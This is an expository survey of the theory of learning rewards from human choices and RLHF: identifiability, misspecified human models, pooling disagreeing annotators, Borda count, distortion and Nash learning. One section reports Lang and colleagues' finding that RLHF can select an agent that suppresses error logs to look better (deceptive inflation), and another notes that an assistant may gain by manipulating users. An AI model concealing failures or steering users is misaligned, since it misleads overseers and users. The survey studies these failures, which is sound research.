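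Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage an assistant can do by acting on the wrong reward as regret, the difference between the most value it could have achieved under the true reward and the value it did achieve. They apply a theorem, proved by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2017, that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, if an assistant must choose between two answers, each worth between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, for giving an answer worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Tossing a fair coin limits its expected regret to 1, half of that, whatever the true values are, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Observing the person can't improve this guarantee, because observation rules out no reward function. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that such a loss is likely.

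### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument against favouring the simplest theory here has two proved steps and one conjecture.

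The first step shows that the three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the person produces the person's policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for such a pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs only a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore within a small constant c of the minimum length.

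The second step reverses the correct explanation. If a planner p and a reward R fit the person's choices, so does the reward −R combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Adding two minus signs turns one explanation into the other, so they are almost equally complex, but they would lead an assistant to pursue opposite goals.

The conjecture is that the explanation most of us would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation has to state the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this detail also depends on who is judging. American and Indian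 participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy alone does not contain these judgements, so the reasonable explanation needs extra information that the degenerate ones do not.

The result depends heavily on this conjecture. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If reversing the planner and the reward adds 10 bits, the prior favours the unreversed explanation by about 1,000 to 1, and no behaviour will change those odds because both explanations predict the same choices. The prior can therefore still usefully favour one explanation over another of "nearly equal" complexity. But if the reasonable explanation needs thousands of extra bits, the prior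 overwhelmingly favours the degenerate pairs. The evidence for that is fairly persuasive but not a proof.

### Objections and normative assumptions

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language's shortest program encoded the correct planner and reward, choosing the simplest explanation would identify them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which basic operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short. The restriction seems fair, because anyone who designed a language to favour the correct explanation would already have to know that explanation.

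Penalising slow programs as well as long ones is another proposal, but it would do little to exclude the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair runs the whole policy once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward's source code can use a shortcut that makes this pair and the remaining one nearly as fast. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair already has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be equally complex would exclude all three, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

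Some researchers try to explain biases as the best use of limited mental resources, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. If this worked, it would provide an independent account of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the approach would be extremely difficult in practice and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

People also work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. A developer has to build them in because they cannot be learned from behaviour alone. A reward model with a positive β already contains one, because it excludes anyone who reliably pursues the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such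 assumptions would let data determine the rest.

One possible way to tell what a person wants is to look inside their decision process. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he has the stronger hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which reward she has. One version would calculate the chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it is below one half. But someone reading the code would have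 to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels at all.

The ambiguity also affects how an assistant interprets its own influence on people. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may like the product, or the advert may have overridden their judgement, and the purchase fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure which explanation is true may still calculate that it gains by steering people towards behaviour that is easy to reward.

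### Choosers who see only part of what happened

A developer who accepts noisy rationality and knows β can recover every utility, up to an added constant, from unlimited comparisons. This is possible because the Bradley–Terry formula gives a different probability for every utility gap, so the choice probabilities determine the gaps. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result and shows that this recovery can fail if the chooser doesn't see everything the model did.

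In this model, a person sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what might have produced it. The person is still noisily rational, but compares the expected values of the two outcomes under those beliefs. If a given outcome always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF learns how good an outcome looks to the person and trains the language model to produce outcomes that look good.

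The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. The agent can use a command that hides any error messages. To the user, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation 11, a failure shown in the log −4, and a hidden failure −5. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and that a user who sees a log mentioning only the drivers thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The user then values that log at (1 − 5)/2, or −2.

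| Agent's plan | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the plan that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better than it would under the best plan because the user overestimates it more. The user prevents this here only by being more than five-sixths sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse plan. If CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, the best plan is to stop after the drivers, yet RLHF selects attempting CUDA without hiding errors, which has an average value of −2.5. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that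 it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

They prove that if each outcome has a fixed observation and the plans RLHF favours differ from the truly best ones, at least one of these two failures occurs. The proof extends to direct preference optimization and treats the user's beliefs as fixed. A user who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, but few annotators have that knowledge or reason that well.

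Modelling the user's beliefs correctly can fix some of this, but not in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user thinks these two kinds of success are equally likely, comparisons reveal only their average value, which is 11. A value of 11 for both fits every choice, but so do values of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success without. Under the second set of values, the plan that hides errors is worth 8 and the open one is worth −1.5. A learner could therefore train the agent to hide its errors even if it knew the user's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

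Linear algebra gives the general condition for when choices reveal the values of outcomes. Lang and colleagues represent the user's beliefs by a matrix that turns these values into the expected values of observations. The choices cannot reveal a change in the values of outcomes if the matrix maps that change to zero and some reward function could still produce the changed values. If zero is the only such change, the choices determine the values up to a constant.

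Their second example passes this test even though it contains an ambiguous log. An agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a numerical library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. If the log shows nothing after Python, the agent either installed NumPy successfully or didn't try. But the user also compares logs with visible failures, which share some of the same steps, and these comparisons determine the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success then follows from the silent log's value, which is an average over the two possibilities. In cases like this, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

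Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated users and exact choice probabilities. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal plan in all four settings. A learner that knew the user's beliefs found the best plan in three of them, though one of those successes was luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, shown in the table above, its plan still hid errors. Using this method with a real annotator would require measuring the annotator's beliefs, and Lang and colleagues doubt that people hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

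The same analysis applies to an ordinary chat answer if the outcome includes whether the answer's claims are true. A confident answer with an error resembles a log with its error messages removed when the annotator can't check the claims. What RLHF learns then depends on how suspicious the annotator is.

### Options the chooser never considered

A person can also see the chosen option clearly and overlook the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught his eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he considered both will conclude that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

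Freedman and colleagues tested this by simulating people who demonstrate a route across a grid with patches of lava. Each person picks the best route from one set, while the robot assumes they chose from a different set. Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch they tried, so the robot often ended up with a good route anyway. The regret came from a few very bad cases. When the best route was missing from the person's set, and each set contained routes that the other lacked, regret averaged 2.1 and reached 24.7 in the worst of 24 runs. When the robot's set included everything the person had considered, regret averaged 0.2.

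The very bad cases arise when a person has only poor options and the best of them is the worst option in the set the robot assumes, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one run, a person who disliked both lava and long routes chose the better of two poor routes, and the robot concluded that the person was seeking out lava and taking as long as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a set that is too large rather than too small. They also prove that the errors cancel on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is as likely to be the person's as the robot's, but real oversights are unlikely to be so symmetrical.

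This problem mostly disappears when an annotator compares two answers, because the options are the two on the screen. It arises again when an annotator ranks nine answers after skimming some of them, and it is most serious for demonstrations, where the annotator writes the answer. If she omits an exception to a legal rule because she has never heard of it, a method that treats every possible answer as an option will count the omission as a preference.

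### How far a small modelling error can spread

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both use maximum likelihood to estimate the reward's parameters θ, and the KL divergence between the true and assumed choosers to measure the model's error.

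The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as with the pressure on a steering wheel. For any assumed model, dataset and tolerance, Hong and colleagues construct a true chooser within that tolerance of the model whose reward is far from the estimate. In their simplest illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. Suppose the person does best with low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1, and so picks 1. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality infers that high numbers are better. The true chooser and the assumed one differ only on that interval, so shrinking it brings them as close as you like, but the only number in the data still lies inside it.

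The theorem states that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. This can't hold in general, because no true parameter is that far away when the estimate is in the middle of the range. The construction does guarantee an error of at least half the width of the range, which is still large. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice because the chooser's bias has to coincide with exactly the actions in the dataset. The construction doesn't carry over to repeated comparisons of two answers, because with only two actions the bias can't be confined to a tiny interval. A written demonstration is closer to the continuous case, because an annotator can write a vast number of slightly different answers.

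The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. For any given action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. The likelihood then has a single clear peak. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL(true chooser ‖ assumed chooser)

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, calculated at the true reward. With unlimited data there is a short argument for the bound. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices, θ* the true parameters and θ' the estimate. The divergence equals the average log-probability under the true chooser minus L(θ*). No model can predict the choices better than the true chooser does, so the divergence is at least L(θ') − L(θ*). Because θ' is the peak of L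 and the curvature is at least c, this difference is at least (c/2) × (θ' − θ*)², and rearranging gives the bound.

The argument also applies to comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the curvature for a single utility gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. If all gaps lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.20. In the earlier example of a pull of 1.0 towards length, 60% of choices went to the long answer, although its true utility was 0.59 lower. The formula predicts 36% at that gap, which gives a divergence of 0.12 and a bound of about 1.25 on the squared error. The actual squared error is 1.0, which is close to the bound and large enough to put the wrong answer first. The bound weakens when people are nearly unanimous. With gaps of up to 3, c falls to about 0.045 and the bound rises to about 5.4.

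Log-concavity can fail in sequential tasks. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up then supports two separate ranges of the parameter, so the likelihood has two peaks.

They also bound the divergence for people who misjudge how the world works or discount the future too heavily. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound is about 500, which is too loose to give any assurance.

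Their experiments are more informative about typical cases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1. There was lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the slipping and others were short-sighted, while the analyst assumed noisy rationality. As their behavior diverged further from that assumption, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily, without sudden jumps. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated people who either misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to play.

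Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people and treated it as the true chooser. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the landing pad's inferred position fell. This is reassuring because nobody designed the bias, but the test was favourable because the better models were mixtures that included the true chooser, and they had to infer only one number.

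### When a wrong model is harmless

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model are harmless. If the developer assumes noisy rationality and needs only to find the best way of behaving, the real person just has to take the best action more often than any other in every situation, and take every action at least occasionally. The probabilities need not follow the Boltzmann formula. To rank all ways of behaving correctly, the person must be exactly noisily rational, though β may differ from the assumed value. If the model instead assumes people are perfectly optimal, no error is harmless under either standard. Allowing for random mistakes therefore offers some protection even when the mistakes aren't quite random, but not when someone usually eats the Doritos while preferring fruit.

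These theorems concern sequential behaviour, but the lemma behind them covers any kind of data, including comparisons. According to the lemma, a wrong model of the chooser is harmless if and only if the real chooser behaves as the assumed chooser would with some other reward that serves the developer's purpose as well as the true one. If the purpose is to rank answers, it is therefore harmless for a person to exaggerate large differences in quality, because the order stays the same. A bias towards longer answers is also harmless as long as it never outweighs a difference in quality.

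The lemma also requires the person's choices to be possible under the assumed model. If they are not, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is the second best, and C is a version of B with an obvious mistake. One annotator favours the better answer in every pair, choosing A over B 51% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 99% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these percentages. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 148 and A wins 106, so the reward model ranks B first. Further failures of this kind arise when the comparisons come from different people.

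Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, go on to measure how large the harm can be, and they are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. They also prove that any error, however small, in the assumed discount factor or model of the environment can do serious damage.

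Much of the disagreement comes from how each pair of papers measures error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be huge for two rewards that rank everything identically, such as a reward and 100 times that reward, and tiny for two small rewards with opposite rankings. Their own measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking, then rescales both rewards to the same size. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B by 0.01 and so picks A 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the inferred gap becomes −0.01. The squared distance between the two gaps is only 0.0004, but the error on the rescaled measure is the largest possible. The inferred ranking is wrong, but the annotator loses only 0.01 when the assistant gives answer B, so for near-ties like this one the squared distance better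 reflects how much the error matters.

The results about discounting differ for another reason. A noisily rational person with discount factor γ behaves identically if the reward gains an extra term

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where Φ can be any function, because the later terms cancel the earlier ones. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.98 therefore can't tell whether Φ is zero or enormous. If the person's true discount factor is 0.99, the terms no longer cancel and leave 0.01 × Φ(next situation) at every step. With Φ in the thousands, this remainder can swamp the real reward. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that rewards are bounded and that only one set of parameters fits the data best. Skalse and Abate regard the second assumption as false in most real problems and criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined. They accept that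 restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their own negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction.

Comparing two complete answers involves no discount factor and no model of how an environment responds, so neither can be wrong. Both are involved when annotators judge an agent partway through a long task. An annotator who expects a delay to matter little, or a risky command to be reversible, will prefer different unfinished work from one who doesn't, even if both want the same final result.

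## Proofs about fitting many people as one noisy chooser

Developers rarely have many choices from any one person, so they pool labels from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. The Bradley–Terry formula treats this pool as a single noisy chooser. When two annotators disagree because they want different things, the formula treats their disagreement as random error.

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1, and the other 30% prefer B by 1.0. B has the higher average utility, by 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.23. If every user is noisily rational with the same β, A wins this share of comparisons:

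0.7 × σ(0.1β) + 0.3 × σ(−β)

| β | A's supporters who choose A | B's supporters who choose B | Comparisons A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 45% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 44% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | 70% |

At β = 5, A wins 44% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. At β = 50, each user makes fewer mistakes, but A wins 70% of comparisons and the reward model incorrectly scores A higher. The ranking switches at a β of about 9.2.

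Noise helps here because people who care less choose against their preference more often. A's supporters barely care, so at β = 5 they choose B 38% of the time, while B's supporters hardly ever choose A. At β = 50 nearly everyone picks their favourite, and each person counts as one vote however much is at stake for them. For small gaps the logistic curve is almost straight, so A's share is close to 1/2 + (β/4) × the average gap. Very noisy choices therefore show which answer is better on average, but A's share stays close to 50%. At β = 0.1 a developer would need about 29,000 comparisons to tell it from 50% with 95% confidence, against about 250 at β = 5.

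Errors carry information about strength of feeling only if they depend on the utility gap. If users choose perfectly except that 10% of their answers are random, A wins 68% however strongly each side feels. The example also depends on everyone having the same β. If A's supporters have β = 50 and B's have β = 5, A again wins 70%.

### Ranking by Borda count

With three or more answers, the pooled percentages may not fit any set of scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry chooser cannot in general represent a mixture of different ones. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an extreme case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, where the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. To fit these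 results, each winner's score would have to exceed the loser's by ln 2, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero.

The fit still produces scores, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

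*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores put answers in the same order as their actual win rates against the whole field. Raising an answer's score improves the fit until its predicted win rate reaches its actual win rate, and worsens the fit after that. At the best fit, the two rates are therefore equal for every answer. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so at the best fit it also means a higher actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. It also assumes that the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently.

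Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. The two orders can differ when an answer divides people. For choosers who make no errors, the Borda count is the average percentile an answer holds in each person's own ranking, so a person's top answer gets the same credit whether they desperately need it or only narrowly prefer it to the rest.

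In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, a third at 0, 1 and 4, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But at β = 1 the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others and comes first, and at β = 3 it wins 64%. Noisier choosers would again give a better result. At β = 0.5 the medium summary wins only 48%, so it no longer comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and note the old criticism that it rewards bland options.

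The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two kinds of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data would not help. They also estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that a different mix of options could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. A language model that writes many near-copies of one answer changes the mix by raising that answer's share.

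### Hidden context and distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator followed and a momentary lapse of attention. Their main illustration is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information low. This spares most users a small annoyance, but a few may miss the chance to attend college as a result.

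Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s marks an answer whose merit depends on something the data leave out. It does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, because it describes variation among choices rather than a shortage of them. A second version assigns a probability to each of several possible scores.

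They tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had been instructed to pick the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The model's input did not include the instruction. In the normal version, the answers' mean scores accounted for 89% of the variation in utility when the training data contained only helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both, so the method did detect that information was missing.

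The mixture of instructions affected how reward models handled jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution cut that rate to 20% in the version that used a normal distribution and 13% in the other, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30% and 32%. The distributions helped because they let the developer avoid answers that some annotators might consider terrible.

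The method cannot recover how strongly people feel, because the comparisons don't record it. It also treats the scores of the two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both.

### Why pairwise comparisons hide who disagrees

If people choose without error and 70% pick A over B, the 70% may prefer A only slightly while the other 30% strongly prefer B, or the reverse. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice formula, including Bradley–Terry.

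The mix of annotator types is equally hard to identify. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) describes each annotator by a list of weights w on features such as length and politeness. If half the annotators have weights w and the other half have −w, they split 50:50 on every pair of answers. A different w with the same half-and-half split would produce the same data, as would annotators who choose by tossing a coin.

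Asking each annotator to choose among three answers can distinguish annotators with opposed preferences from annotators who choose at random. Suppose half the annotators value long, medium and short answers at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. At β = 1 every pair still splits 50:50, but only 5% of annotators pick the medium answer as the best of three, whereas random choosers would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics showing that three-way choices determine the whole distribution of annotators' weights. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough along each feature, and that the answers shown are unrelated to the annotator's type. Many varied pairwise comparisons from each annotator would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very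 large for a language model.

A 50:50 split could also come from hidden ties, where people have no preference but must pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties. Showing the same pair to the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement. If the split reflects fixed tastes, annotators never contradict their own earlier choices. If it is pure noise, they do so half the time, as often as two different annotators contradict each other. Real annotators fall in between. Hidden ties look like noise in this test, so detecting them also requires a "no preference" button.

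Repeated labels show that the split between users is lasting, but they still don't show which side cares more. In the 70/30 example at β = 50, two different users disagree 42% of the time, while a user contradicts their own earlier choice less than 1% of the time, whichever side they are on.

Shirali and colleagues found that when one person of every type labels each pair, average utility can be recovered by keeping only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds of a unanimous choice of A against a unanimous choice of B are exp(β × the sum of people's utility gaps), so unanimous verdicts favour the answer with the higher average utility more often than the other. But unanimity can be very rare. With seven people who prefer A by 0.1 and three who prefer B by 1.0, all ten choose B about once in 900 panels at β = 5, and less than once in a trillion at β = 50. Shirali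 and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such labels must discard the split verdicts to find the answer with the higher average utility. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding labels, provided the developer knows each person's type.

### How much average utility training can lose

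These results do not show whether the damage is large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. They give every answer a utility between 0 and 1 for each user and assume that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with a shared β. For a given population, they take the highest average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve, and divide it by the average utility that the trained model achieves with unlimited comparisons. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, so a distortion of 3 means that average utility may be as low as a third of the best achievable.

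In the 70/30 example at β = 50, if everyone values their less preferred answer at 0, A averages 0.07 and B averages 0.30, so choosing A gives a ratio of 4.3. If A's supporters instead value the answers at 1.0 and 0.9, the averages are 0.70 and 0.93 and the ratio falls to 1.3, although no one's choices change. Large ratios arise only when most people get little from either answer.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

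(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to 1 for small β and close to β/2 for large β. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons all split 50:50. At β = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The special answer averages 0.048 and the others 0.0095, a fifth as much. Since every pair splits evenly, a developer can only guess which answer is special, and with many answers the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

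The factor β/2 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A preference of size 1 can move someone's choice probability by at most 1/2, from 50% to 100%, while a tiny preference moves it by β/4 per unit of utility. Weak preferences therefore get up to β/2 times as much influence per unit of utility as strong ones. *The Sign Estimator* reports the same imbalance in standard preference training and proposes a simple alternative.

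RLHF's distortion can exceed the unavoidable minimum. Without a KL restriction, training puts all the probability on the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that for large β the resulting distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. They also prove that it never exceeds the square of the minimum, which is 25 at β = 10. The square appears because a Borda count compares answers only through their results against the other answers, so the logistic curve distorts the comparison twice, once in the best answer's results and once in the winner's.

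A limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, which has the same effect as a KL penalty of some strength λ, can make the loss grow exponentially with β. In an example with three answers and β = 10, nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but 3 users in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. On average, X is worth about 330 times as much as Y. Yet Y beats Z in about 3.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and X beats Z in only 2.7, because Y's few supporters choose it nearly every time. If Z appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as X or Y, those comparisons dominate the fit and Y gets a higher score than X. This would not matter if training could move the model to Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the KL limit keeps it that way, training can only shift the model between X and Y, and the scores shift it toward Y.

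If the developer selects the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. All these results also hold for direct preference optimization.

The exponential example requires an answer that appears often in the comparisons but that the model hardly ever writes. Developers often compare answers from the model they are about to train, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model. Their lower bounds are also for the worst-case population. If users choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the unavoidable factor is about 2.34, a factor they consider quite reasonable.

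Older research on voting found that when voters make no errors, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even under rules that choose the winner partly by chance. By contrast, the bound of about β/2 holds for any number of answers, because noisy choices contain some information about how much people care.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a game between two language models instead of assigning scores to answers. Both models stay within the KL limit. Each writes an answer, and a model's payoff is the probability that a random user prefers its answer minus the probability that the user prefers the other. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no permitted rival can beat in more than half of comparisons on average. In the circular case, where each answer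 beats the next two thirds of the time, the equilibrium model gives each of the three answers a third of the probability.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, about β/2 for large β, with or without a KL limit and however the developer selects the pairs. The Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons with any permitted rival, including the model with the highest average utility. The logistic curve can exaggerate the Nash model's merit relative to that model's by at most the lowest possible distortion, so the Nash model's average utility is lower by at most the same factor. In the example with X, Y and Z, Nash learning would favour X, which beats Y in 73% of direct comparisons.

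| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Exponential in β, or unlimited if the pairs are not independent draws |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning can still choose badly despite having the best worst-case guarantee. With only two answers, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, so in the 70/30 example at β = 50 it makes the same mistake as RLHF.

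Both methods also give everyone the same model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to services that know something about each user. The method achieves the optimal distortion bound for many overlapping groups at once, with each group measured against the best single policy for that group. When a group's members share a favourite answer, the loss is close to zero. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and trained on one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. In the 70/30 example, giving each side its favourite would raise average utility from 0.30 to 0.37, but the developer would have to know which side each person is on.

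### Whether average utility is the right goal

All these are losses only if the developer should maximise average utility. Elections are designed to ignore how strongly voters feel, and by that standard A is the right choice in the 70/30 example, as the error-free data indicate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Average utility also requires a common scale on which one person's 1.0 equals another's, and choices don't provide one because they don't separate strength of preference from β.

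Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. A rule such as maximising the worst-off person's utility therefore depends on information that can't be inferred from people's choices. Weighted averages avoid this problem, and equal weights seem the natural default. Shirali and colleagues accept that the decision is ultimately social and political, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

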